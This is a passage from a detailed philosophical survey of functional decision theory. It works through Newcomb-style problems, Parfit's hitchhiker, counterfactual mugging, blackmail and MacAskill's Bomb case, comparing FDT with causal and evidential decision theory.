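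The puzzle arises from judging whether the players share a decision function by what they end up doing. If both are deterministic and receive the same inputs, they share a function before either acts, and Fiona will defect because he does. That would show that neither follows FDT. If some chance event makes them choose differently, they were only likely to agree, and she would take that into account as she does with a fallible predictor.

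### Conditional probability in place of dependence

The agent could determine what changes with her algorithm more simply, without impossible worlds or a graph. She could compare what she would expect to find if she learned that her algorithm was disposed to take one box with what she would expect if she learned that it was disposed to take both. The June 2026 essay on Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into updateless EDT, a theory on which the agent asks which disposition would be the best news, given the probabilities she held before she observed anything.

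The essay supports this with a case in which a gene correlates strongly with two-boxing. The predictor looks only at the gene, which the agent's choice does not affect. If the agent learned that her algorithm was disposed to take one box, she would think it likely that she lacked the gene and that the box was full. She would therefore take one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend taking both. The same reasoning would lead her to refrain from smoking in the lesion case, and defenders of FDT count refraining there as a decisive mistake in EDT.

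She could try counting only what she would learn about other algorithms, since lung cancer isn't an algorithm. In the author's counterexample, a program checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. If she learned that her own algorithm yielded "refrain", she would expect the program to have found no lesion, so she would still refrain. The author concludes that FDT needs a way to measure how closely two algorithms are related without relying on correlation between their outputs or on irrelevant similarities such as a shared sense of humour.

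A follower of FDT can partly answer the gene example. She would learn what FDT outputs, which is narrower than learning what kind of algorithm she has. A gene can influence which algorithm someone follows, but not what FDT outputs for given inputs. If she is already certain that she follows FDT, learning its output tells her nothing about her genes. The same goes for the program that checks for the lesion. But Eve could reason the same way if she were certain of her own decision rule and did not yet know its output. In that case, FDT and EDT are much closer than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

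The critic's charge describes a theory that some supporters of FDT already want. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares report that some functional decision theorists hope to condition directly on logical facts, which would give "an evidential version of FDT". Yudkowsky and Soares do not adopt this version because nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works when the condition is logically false.

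The step-by-step argument about the two programs also partly supplies the measure the critic wants. The program in the red room can suppose what its own output is and derive its twin's, but Fiona cannot suppose what FDT outputs and derive the result of a medical scan. Whether such a derivation exists depends on logic, not on how often two things have occurred together. When two algorithms are only similar, as a person's way of thinking might be to a brother's, there may be no derivation in either direction, and the critic's question remains open.

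### Formal work on logical counterfactuals

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses two attempts to build agents that reason along these lines, one using graphical models and the other using proof search. The FDT equation follows the graphical approach, which requires somebody to supply the graph.

An agent who uses proof search looks for proofs that a given output of her own program would lead to a given payoff. She doesn't need a graph, but she runs into the problem of false suppositions. Suppose she can take $1 or $100, and she somehow proves in advance that she will take the $1. "If I take the $100, I get nothing" is then provable too, because in ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. She compares $1 with nothing and takes the $1, which makes the original proof correct. An agent who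 can prove too much about herself may therefore choose badly.

She could use probabilities instead of proofs, but then she has the same difficulty as Eve with options that have probability 0. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points this out for updateless decision theory. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty might help. Such a theory would tell an agent what probability to give a mathematical statement she has neither proved nor disproved.

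There is now such a theory, called logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes it as a market in which each arithmetical sentence is a stock. The agent prices every sentence each day, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. The prices behave like probabilities even though she doesn't yet know everything that follows from her beliefs.

Demski considers this a substantial answer to the complaint that a probability function must be certain of every logical consequence, but he says it has not produced the counterfactuals that FDT needs. So far it has yielded what he calls a "logically uncertain evidential conditional", which is closer to EDT than to FDT and agrees with FDT on only some problems. He is more optimistic about a toy theory based on the logic of provability. Its agents are deterministic, but they can compare options because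 they can treat an option as possible in a well-defined sense that depends on what they can prove. The theory covers only simple, fully specified agents.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) bears on Schwarz's demand for coherence. It starts from two requirements for a useful theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and somebody should be able to obtain its probabilities. On a standard set of axioms by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, no theory can meet both requirements. In particular, no computer program can calculate a probability function over arithmetic that respects every logical entailment.

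So no computable agent has fully coherent beliefs about arithmetic, even before she supposes anything impossible. This makes Fiona's incoherence less specific to FDT. But it doesn't restore Joyce's theorem, and Carl can reply that he rarely needs beliefs about arithmetic to choose an act. The paper mentions one possible way forward, which is to use probabilities over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict one another.

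Logicians have discussed similar worlds in connection with counterpossibles. On the classic accounts of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every counterpossible is true because no possible world makes it false. Timothy Williamson has defended this view, while Berit Brogaard, Joe Salerno and others have argued that some counterpossibles are false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) continues this work and cites both sides. A logic in which some counterpossibles are false would stop Fiona from concluding that box B would hold a round square. But she could not infer from that logic alone that the predictor's forecast changes with her function while the lesion stays the same.

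### Whether causal graphs are better founded

MacAskill concludes that without an account of its conditionals, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski accepts that the problem is serious. It would seem damning to him if some other approach could avoid it, but he doesn't think any can. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2010 that CDT also takes a description of the causal structure as given. Demski argues that if lacking a method for finding the graph disqualifies FDT, it should count against CDT too.

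Yudkowsky and Soares say that their equation for FDT has weaker foundations than the one for CDT, because Judea Pearl has explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure it has a satisfactory solution within Pearl's framework.

Demski suspects that learning logical structure may sometimes be easier than learning causal structure. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself will find that the simulation always makes the same choice as the robot. The robot could readily infer that it controls the simulation directly. Discovering that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent would take more work. This is a good point about what an agent would be inclined to believe, but it doesn't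 show that the inference is correct. A causal decision theorist would say that the robot had made a mistake.

Demski also argued that CDT needs logical counterfactuals in any case, because physics is mathematics and so physical counterfactuals are ultimately mathematical. Another reader replied that a physical system can have well-defined causal counterfactuals without logical ones, if we change the system's state at one moment and let its laws run from there. The change itself breaks the laws, but what follows is clear. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

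The two kinds of graph still differ in what randomised trials can test. The trials that MacDermott and colleagues describe can show what an act or a decision rule causes, but nobody can randomly assign an output to a function without making it a different function.

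## Choosing after the predictor's action is visible

In the problems so far, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor has done. FDT's advice becomes stranger when she can see it, because of the second difference between the CDT and FDT equations. Carl, who follows CDT, conditions on what he observes, whereas Fiona, who follows FDT, uses what she observes to choose which variable to set.

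After observing x, Carl discards every possibility in which he would have seen something else and compares the effects of his acts in the rest. Fiona instead sets her function's output for x and recomputes everything that depends on it. That may include the chance that she would see x at all, so her calculation keeps possibilities that she can see are not actual.

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Fiona is ignoring information, since if she had seen something else, she would have set a different variable and perhaps acted differently. In ordinary life the two methods give the same result. If Fiona sees rain, she looks for the best output for that observation. That output makes a difference only in possibilities where it rains, so she takes an umbrella, as Carl does. The methods disagree when the output for one observation also affects what happens in possibilities where she sees something else.

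### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The problem, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is whether the agent should pay once the driver has taken her to the city.

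Carl sees that he is in the city, where paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him nothing, so he refuses. Eve, who follows EDT, also refuses, because once she is safe, learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Both can foresee in the desert that they would refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them to die.

Fiona compares the two outputs her function could have for the situation of being in the city:

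> Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
>
> Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

In the first line, the 1% is the chance that the driver mistakes an honest promise for a lie, and in the second it is the chance that she believes a false promise. Fiona pays, because −$10,990 is better than −$990,000. By the same calculation, she would still pay if the driver were right only 50.03% of the time.

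Nobody disputes these figures as a comparison of two dispositions, but Carl objects that he isn't choosing between dispositions. Anyone who has reached the city is safe from the desert and can keep $1,000 by refusing to pay. The hitchhiker who does best is the rare one who fooled the driver with a lie and kept the money.

A lie detector tests what the agent believes she will do, and that belief may be wrong. If Carl sincerely but wrongly expected to pay, he would pass the test, reach the city and then refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also assume that Carl and Eve know what they would do, and then treat the driver as predicting whether the agent will pay.

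### Two transparent boxes

If we understand the driver that way, the hitchhiker's problem matches a version of Newcomb's problem from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. The agent sees that both are full.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Result | Transparent Newcomb | Result |
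|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Sees a full box and takes only box B | $1,000,000 |
| Reaches the city and refuses | $0 | Sees a full box and takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Sees an empty box and takes both | $1,000 |

Each result on the right is $1,001,000 higher than the one on the left. Adding the same amount to every outcome cannot change which option is best, so anyone who pays the driver for financial reasons should also leave the $1,000 behind. The table omits only the case where an agent sees an empty box, takes it alone and gets nothing.

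Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may picture the abandoned $1,000 most vividly in the box problem and death in the desert in the hitchhiker problem, or that refusing to pay feels like betraying a rescuer. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. That seems fair, but it also weakens the support that FDT gets from the hitchhiker problem. If an agent would rather lose $1,000 than break her word to someone who saved her life, she should pay under CDT too. A cleaner test would replace the driver with a machine and require the agent to burn the money.

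Carl and Eve take both transparent boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Fiona's graph has separate variables for her output on seeing a full box and on seeing an empty one. The prediction determines which she sees, and therefore which output her body carries out. If she sets the first output to "both boxes", the predictor has probably foreseen it and left the box empty, so her body probably never carries it out. Assuming that she would take both boxes if box B were empty, "one box" is worth $990,010 and "both boxes" is worth $11,000, so when she sees a full box she takes only that one and leaves the $1,000.

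Yudkowsky and Soares's expression for this calculation includes the condition that Fiona observes a full box, but the sums that follow don't use it. If they did, "both boxes" would be worth $1,001,000, and Fiona would take both. So an agent who conditioned on what she saw could accept all of FDT's claims about mathematical functions and still agree with Carl here. *Cheating Death in Damascus* states the general claim as "Subjunctive dependence is not time-sensitive", but whether the agent should set aside what she has already learned is a separate question.

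The claim that a present choice settles a past disposition is much harder to believe when the agent can see what the predictor did. In the original problem, an agent can say that box B would be empty if she took both boxes, and for all she knows it is empty. When the box is transparent and she sees the million inside, she knows it is not. If she then takes both boxes, she leaves with $1,001,000, and the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes. Her choice may still be evidence about the kind of person she is, but it gives her no new information about the box.

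Kment's argument for one-boxing presumably fails here too, because it relied on the agent not knowing which past she had. An agent who sees the million knows the part of the past that affects her winnings, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more in every past she still considers possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they feel some pull toward the thought that an agent who sees two full boxes could simply take both. They answer that an agent inclined to do so finds an empty box 99 times out of 100. This is a good reason to hope that one lacks the inclination. Carl would reply that these odds concern who gets to see a full box, and that he already sees one.

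### Choosing a whole policy

Fiona's method is close to updateless choice, in which the agent chooses a policy and then does whatever it assigns to what she has seen. A policy π is a rule that assigns an act π(x) to each possible observation x. In symbols:

> π* = argmax over π of Σₒ P(o | do(policy = π)) · U(o)
>
> ACT = π*(x)

Here o is a possible outcome, U(o) is its utility, and P gives the probabilities the agent held before the observation. The observation x appears only in the second line, where she looks up what to do. For the transparent boxes there are four policies:

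| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. Whether to take both when it is empty depends on what the predictor was forecasting. If she instead fills the box only for people who would take one box whatever they saw, the best policy is always to take one box, and an agent she misjudged would leave the $1,000 and get nothing. Schwarz describes his predictor simply as forecasting one-boxing, and says that a follower of CDT does better than a follower of FDT even on seeing an empty box. This is true with the second kind of predictor but not with the first.

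Updateless choice gives the same advice as conditioning when two requirements hold. The policy must not affect the chance of making each observation, and what follows an observation must depend only on the act chosen there. The expected value of a policy is then a sum with a separate term for each observation:

> E(V | do(policy = π)) = Σₓ P(x) · E(V | x, π(x))

The agent can maximise each term separately, so she loses nothing by conditioning on x first. That is why Fiona and Carl both take an umbrella. The hitchhiker's problem does not meet the first requirement, because her policy affects whether she reaches the city.

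It can matter whether an agent chooses a whole policy or, as in the 2017 equation for FDT, one output at a time. For example, suppose two copies of an agent each see a light, one red and one green, and win a prize if they press different buttons. If the agent sets only her output for "red", and thinks her output for "green" is equally likely to be either button, she has no reason to prefer one button to the other. She is certain to win if she instead chooses a policy such as "left for red, right for green".

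*Cheating Death in Damascus* calls FDT a generalization of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Soares and Levinstein also refer readers to Dai for how their favoured version of FDT differs from the simpler equation in the paper.

Under updateless CDT, which doesn't use logical dependence, an agent also pays the driver and takes only one transparent box, provided that the driver or predictor examines her decision rule beforehand. Carl and Fiona's disagreement over the visible million is therefore mainly about how to use evidence.

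### What a causal decision theorist holds fixed

CDT itself must be formulated carefully to use evidence properly. *Decision and Foreknowledge* (Gallow 2021) describes an agent who can buy a ticket for $50 that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. An oracle who has foreseen the toss tells her that the coin will land tails. Some versions of CDT use the objective chances at the time of her choice to work out what would happen if she bought the ticket. If the chance of heads is still 50%, buying is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25, so on these versions she should buy a ticket that she knows will lose.

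Gallow calls this terrible advice and blames the account of supposition, not CDT. He argues that when an agent supposes she acts differently, she should hold fixed everything causally independent of her choice, even if it is a matter of chance. The toss doesn't depend on whether she buys the ticket, and she knows the coin will land tails, so buying is worth −$50.

By the same principle, Carl holds the visible million fixed. The parallel is not exact, because Gallow is concerned with information caused by future events, whereas the full box is an ordinary fact about the present. Gallow's case does not count against Fiona either. The oracle's report depends on the coin, not on her policy, so her best policy is to buy the ticket if she hears "heads" and refuse it if she hears "tails". Before the oracle speaks, that policy is worth $50 and always buying is worth $25, so Fiona too refuses the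 losing ticket.

Gallow also proposes an explanation for the intuitions that favour evidential reasoning. Suppose two boxes each contain $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw the agent taking the left box, and $10 if the predictor foresaw the agent taking the right. As the agent leans towards the left box, she becomes more confident that it contains $100, and so feels as if she controls the contents. Gallow recommends imagining that a friend makes the choice while the agent looks inside the boxes. From the agent's perspective, neither box is then better to take.

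In transparent Newcomb, the agent already has this better-informed view. A causal decision theorist can say that the agent should therefore have no illusion of control. But if no illusion remains, Gallow's diagnosis does not explain why Fiona still takes one box. Her choice does not change her confidence that the box is full, and her argument never relied on such a change.

### Paying for a possibility that did not occur

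In a case called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $1,000,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the money.

Carl and Eve refuse, because paying gets them nothing. An updateless agent compares her two policies using the probabilities she held before the toss. If the predictor is perfect, she pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0.

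This case breaks the second requirement for conditioning to be harmless. The agent's policy has no effect on the coin, but what she would do on tails affects what she would get on heads. The case also separates updateless choice from the claim about the past. A hitchhiker who pays can say that she is alive because the driver foresaw that she would pay. But nothing good in the past or future of an agent who pays after tails depends on her paying, because she could have received the million only on heads, and she knows the coin landed tails.

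The advice depends on which earlier probabilities she uses. If she uses those she held after seeing the coin land, heads has probability 0 and she refuses to pay. The difficulty is worse when the predictor uses a distant digit of pi, asking for $1,000 if the digit is odd and, if it is even, rewarding anyone it predicts would have paid. An agent who has not worked out the digit might reasonably give "even" a probability of 50%, but once she works out that it is odd, she knows it could never have been even.

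With these payoffs, she pays if her earlier probability for "even" was above about 0.1%. A beginner would therefore pay, but someone who had always known the digit would refuse. The phrase "before the observation" leaves open how far back she should go, so a theory that evaluates policies by earlier beliefs needs a reason for choosing one starting point over another.

### Precommitment and the value of information

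Yudkowsky and Soares give two arguments for leaving the visible $1,000 behind, besides the argument that people who do so end up richer. The first is about precommitment, an earlier step that causes one's later self to act in a chosen way. If Carl or Eve knew in advance that they would face a transparent Newcomb problem, each would commit to taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if committing to an act is rational, so is behaving predictably as though one had committed. Committing takes foresight and may cost money, but Fiona takes one box without having committed beforehand.

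Carl can accept that he should have committed without accepting that he should now take one box. Binding himself before the prediction would have caused the predictor to fill the box, but leaving the $1,000 now would only make him $1,000 poorer. Suppose someone pays an agent a million dollars to swallow a pill that will make her give a stranger $1,000 tomorrow. She should swallow it, but if the pill turns out to be a dud, it does not follow that she should give the stranger the money anyway.

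A defender of FDT would say that this agent was paid for swallowing a pill, whereas the predictor pays for the act she foresees. This difference is real, but it favours one-boxing only if an agent should care about what depends on their decision function as well as what depends on their act. The argument from precommitment therefore assumes much of what it is meant to prove. It also relies on a commitment that Carl, by his own theory, never had reason to make if he first hears of the problem after the predictor has examined him.

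Yudkowsky and Soares also object that CDT does not recommend its own use. Given the chance, Carl would change himself to stop following CDT in future problems of this kind, but he would still follow it in any that had already begun. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a theory with this consequence can be the correct account of rational choice. Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept the consequence and hold that such inconsistency over time is rational. Fiona does not want to change in this way, because in her hypotheticals a disposition to take both boxes leads to an empty box.

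The second argument starts from a widely accepted principle in economics that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Suppose Eve can wear a blindfold that stops her from seeing whether box B is full, and the predictor foresees whether she will wear it and what she will then do. Without the blindfold, she would take both boxes whether or not box B was full, so she expects $11,000. With it, she would take only box B and expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing whether box B is full.

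This is a serious problem for EDT but not for Carl, who takes both boxes with or without a blindfold and so would not pay for one. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument only against EDT.

Information helps Fiona, or at least does not hurt her, because she can always adopt a policy of acting the same way whatever she sees. But this holds only if nobody treats her differently for having looked. A hostage may sensibly shut her eyes to avoid seeing her kidnapper's face, since he may kill anyone who could identify him, and Fiona would do the same. So paying to avoid information is not always irrational. The argument works against Eve because her own later choice makes the information harmful.

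Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that both arguments get their force from the argument about utility. If binding or blinding oneself were important for getting more utility, they would plausibly recommend it.

### A letter from a blackmailer

In the cases so far, Fiona gives up $1,000, but blackmail can cost her far more. A blackmailer has written a program that, if run, will publish a secret and cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, the victim can stop it only by paying $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want the secret to come out, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When it runs, the program sends the victim a letter.

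Carl and Eve pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and so has good reason to threaten them. Fiona considers what her decision procedure should output when she has received the letter. She refuses, because if the output is "pay", she will almost certainly receive the letter and lose $1,000, whereas if it is "refuse", a perfect predictor never sends the letter.

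If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, Fiona's choice depends on how often this happens. Let ε be the probability of that mistake. Then:

> Pay: −$1,000
>
> Refuse: −ε × $1,000,000

When ε is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so she refuses. When ε is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second percentage as 0.011%, evidently a slip.) In the first case she refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her a million dollars.

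Refusing blackmail makes sense only if the predictor is far more accurate than the transparent Newcomb problem requires. In that problem, Fiona gives up $1,000 to get a million, so a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough. When she refuses blackmail, she risks a million to avoid losing $1,000, so the blackmailer must wrongly threaten fewer than one refuser in a thousand. FDT would presumably recommend paying most human blackmailers, unless refusing would discourage later threats.

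Another letter shows that Fiona does not treat everything in the past as depending on her choice. The agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Eve pays, because paying is proof that she has no termites. Carl and Fiona refuse. In Fiona's hypotheticals, her output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. Soares and Levinstein observe that paying would change only the circumstances in which the letter comes, which would not make her better off.

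Schwarz objects that a person who has already received a threat cannot choose not to be blackmailed. This objection applies to the first letter. In his version, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz considers it insane not to pay, but concedes that this is not much of an argument, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

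His example is less damaging than it looks, because FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is extremely accurate. If ruin is worth −$1,000,000 and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, Fiona refuses only when ε is below one in a million. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in 10,000, refusing costs her $100 on average, so she pays the dollar instead. But if the blackmailer is accurate enough, she accepts ruin to save a dollar, and Schwarz's objection applies in full.

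One reader replied to Schwarz that an FDT agent could not receive the letter if the blackmailer were infallible, so receiving it would show that she was not going to follow FDT. Schwarz pointed out that his blackmailer can make mistakes. Another defender of FDT argued that the person weighing the threat might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, and that her decision determines whether she is the real one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

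The defender's reply would be stronger if the blackmailer made her forecast by running a simulation that could not tell itself apart from the victim. The victim might then be the simulation, and her refusal might cause the blackmailer not to send the real letter, which even Carl would have to consider. But a blackmailer who relies on notes or a good knowledge of character creates no simulation that the victim might be, so the victim knows the threat is real. She must then decide whether to weigh the threats she would have avoided by being a refuser against the one she has received.

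## The Bomb case and the objection from known outcomes

Fiona, who follows functional decision theory (FDT), refuses to pay a sufficiently accurate blackmailer even after the threat has arrived. William MacAskill devised a harsher case, in which the agent knows the outcome of each option and FDT recommends the one that kills her.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* presents a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb. Taking that box will set it off, and the agent will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the agent's choice by simulating her. The predictor was to put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and nothing there if she forecast Left. Her forecasts are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had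 forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She has a happy life and knows that she will never meet anyone else or face another predicted choice.

Carl, who follows causal decision theory (CDT), and Eve, who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), both pay the $100. Fiona takes Left. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of the theory, acknowledges that much of the criticism of FDT centres on recommendations like this one.

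MacAskill thinks Fiona violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain which state the world is in, and what utility each act would yield, should choose the act with the highest utility. Expected utility is a tool for dealing with uncertainty, so an agent who has none does not need it. MacAskill holds that any plausible decision theory must respect this principle. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever she counts as part of her evidence, and that he could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

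### How Fiona arrives at Left

Fiona sets the output of her decision function for the situation in which she sees the bomb. If that output is "Left", the simulation also took Left, so the predictor almost certainly left that box empty and Fiona takes it without paying anything. If the output is "Right", the predictor almost certainly put the bomb in Left and Fiona pays $100.

Let ε be the predictor's error rate, and let *D* be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. If the simulation sees what the agent sees, and she would take Left for free whenever it was empty, then her two policies for the sight of a bomb are worth:

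> Left: ε × (−*D*) + (1 − ε) × $0
>
> Right: (1 − ε) × (−$100) + ε × $0

The last term covers the case where the predictor wrongly forecasts Left, so an agent who would have paid finds an empty box instead. With ε at 10⁻²⁴, Right costs almost exactly $100. Left costs less if *D* is below about $10²⁶. *The Omnizoid-Heighn FDT Debate #1*, in which Heighn defends FDT, gives the same threshold as $100 trillion trillion. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, Left costs 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average.

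With *D* at $1,000,000, Left has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's error rate ε is below about one in 10,000, and MacAskill's rate is far smaller than that. Doubts about the predictor's record therefore make little difference to Fiona's choice. Anyone who really saw the bomb and was about to take Left would have good reason to suspect that somebody had misinformed her, but Fiona uses the probabilities she held before she saw it. Suppose she had allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor merely tosses a coin. The average error rate would then be about one in two million, and Left would cost her 50 cents on average, so she would still take it.

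One reader of MacAskill's critique complained that the case exploits a familiar bias about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death, although they run much larger risks every day. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 5% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $50 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $95. Fiona takes Left, and if she sees the fine there, she pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100. This is easier to accept than burning to death, but it violates Guaranteed Payoffs just as clearly, so the objection doesn't depend on the bomb.

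### What the simulation sees

Several readers noticed that MacAskill had not specified what the simulation sees, and Fiona's choice depends on it. Suppose the simulation sees an empty box on the left. It takes that box, as anyone would, and the predictor forecasts Left. A real agent who then finds a bomb knows that this is the predictor's one mistake. The forecast did not depend on what Fiona's function outputs when she sees a bomb, so changing that output affects only what happens after the mistake. The expected loss is ε × *D* for Left and ε × $100 for Right, so Fiona takes Right, as Carl and Eve do.

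If the simulation sees the bomb and the note, the forecast depends on what Fiona does when she sees them, and she takes Left. But one reader pointed out that this makes the predictor's task look circular. The predictor has to know whether the agent will find a bomb before she can show the simulation the right scene, but that depends on what the simulation does.

Another reader thought the agent should ignore the note, since she can't know whether it is honest. A third answered that the note was only "set-dressing" and that glass windows in the boxes would work just as well.

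Elias Schmied rewrote the case in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), crediting a comment by Stuart Armstrong for showing that the original was unclear. In Schmied's version, Bomb*, both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the bomb in Left. Right contains a glitter bomb, so choosing it means a few hours of cleaning instead of a $100 fee. The predictor, Omega, forecast what she would choose if she saw a bomb in Left. He put a bomb in Left if he forecast that she would choose Right, and otherwise left the box empty. That forecast has an error rate of one in a trillion trillion.

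This removes the ambiguity and the circularity. Omega answers one hypothetical question about the agent, and he can answer it whatever she ends up seeing. Schmied also drops the simulation, since Omega might predict in some other way. Fiona now takes Left if she would accept a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death to save a few hours of cleaning.

In Bomb*, no policy both keeps the bomb away and lets Fiona escape if it appears. Taking Left unless she sees a bomb in it means taking Right when there is a bomb, and Omega plants bombs for people who follow that policy.

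Schmied compares his case to the transparent Newcomb problem but says his is "optimized for counterintuitiveness". In the transparent Newcomb problem, Fiona leaves the visible $1,000 behind in the situation where an accurate predictor would put her. When she sees the bomb and takes Left, she is in a situation that people like her almost never face, and she has already missed out on the benefit of being such a person.

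### Whether the agent might be the simulation

If the predictor used a simulation that saw the bomb, a defender of FDT can say that the agent does not know whether she is the simulation or the real person. One reader of MacAskill's critique argued that, given the stated probabilities, she is almost certainly the simulation. If the agent is someone who takes Left, the simulation always sees a bomb, but the real person sees one only once in a trillion trillion cases. So taking Left almost certainly burns nobody and saves a real person $100.

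These odds assume that she will take Left. If she will take Right, the simulation and the real person will almost certainly both see a bomb, and she has no reason to think she is one rather than the other. Carl could therefore reach either answer, even if he cared about the real person as much as himself. If he expects to take Left, he will think he is almost certainly simulated, so Left will look better. If he expects to take Right, he will think there is an even chance that he is real, so Right will look better. The argument explains how someone could sensibly take Left, but it doesn't show that Carl should.

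*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* rejects the argument on two grounds. One is that the agent is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't, so she can know she is not the simulation. But a reader of MacAskill's critique had suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious.

Fiona does not need to settle that question. An accurate simulation would go through a counterpart of all her reasoning, including the step "I am conscious, so I am not the simulation." If she concludes from this that she should take Right, so does the simulation, and the predictor plants the bomb. The real agent would be correct about which one she is and the simulation would be mistaken, but both would make the same choice. The stipulation therefore removes any reason for taking Left that depends on the agent's doubt about who she is. Fiona still has her reason, because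 it depends on the link between her choice and the forecast, which the stipulation does not break.

The essay's other objection is that decision theory usually assumes a self-interested agent. If she is the simulation, she has no reason to save the person outside $100. A reader of MacAskill's critique had already made this argument in more detail. A simulated agent will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her. A self-interested agent should therefore take Right.

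According to this reader, updateless decision theory cannot represent such a person's values. It assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me", so it treats an agent as caring equally about all her copies. The reader considered this a problem for a theory of human choice, since people plausibly do have such selfish values, but not for AI design, since an AI need not have them.

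Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left before she opened her eyes. But she did not, and a participant admitted having no answer to a person who took Right because she had never bound herself, unless her kind of selfishness was itself a mistake.

Schmied, who is sympathetic to FDT, thinks the simulation argument gives people a useful intuition but doesn't answer the question of what to do "if you are in the situation" (from the comments on his post). In Bomb*, there may be no simulation that the agent could be.

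### Making the bad situation inconsistent

Nate Soares gave another reply in an exchange that MIRI posted in 2017, two years before MacAskill published the case. An anonymous correspondent suspected that problems with perfect predictors often contradict themselves. Soares agreed that they contain contradictory possibilities but said that every decision problem does. A deterministic program that considers five acts will perform only one of them, so a complete description of the program contradicts its performing any of the other four. He thinks the point of writing such a program is to make bad outcomes contradictory, or at least very unlikely.

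He illustrates this with the agent who chooses between $1 and $100 and whose choice may be reversed by a cosmic ray. Somebody tells her that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her. This can be true of Eve but not of Carl or Fiona, who would take the $100 anyway. Soares counts it in a theory's favour if a description of its follower in a bad situation turns out to be inconsistent.

He applies the same idea to the letter about termites. The house has termites or not, and the letter arrives or not, which makes four combinations. A perfect predictor who keeps her word allows only two of them:

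| | House with termites | House without termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter | Letter |
| She would refuse | Letter | No letter |

The agent's choice determines which row is consistent but not which column she is in, so she refuses.

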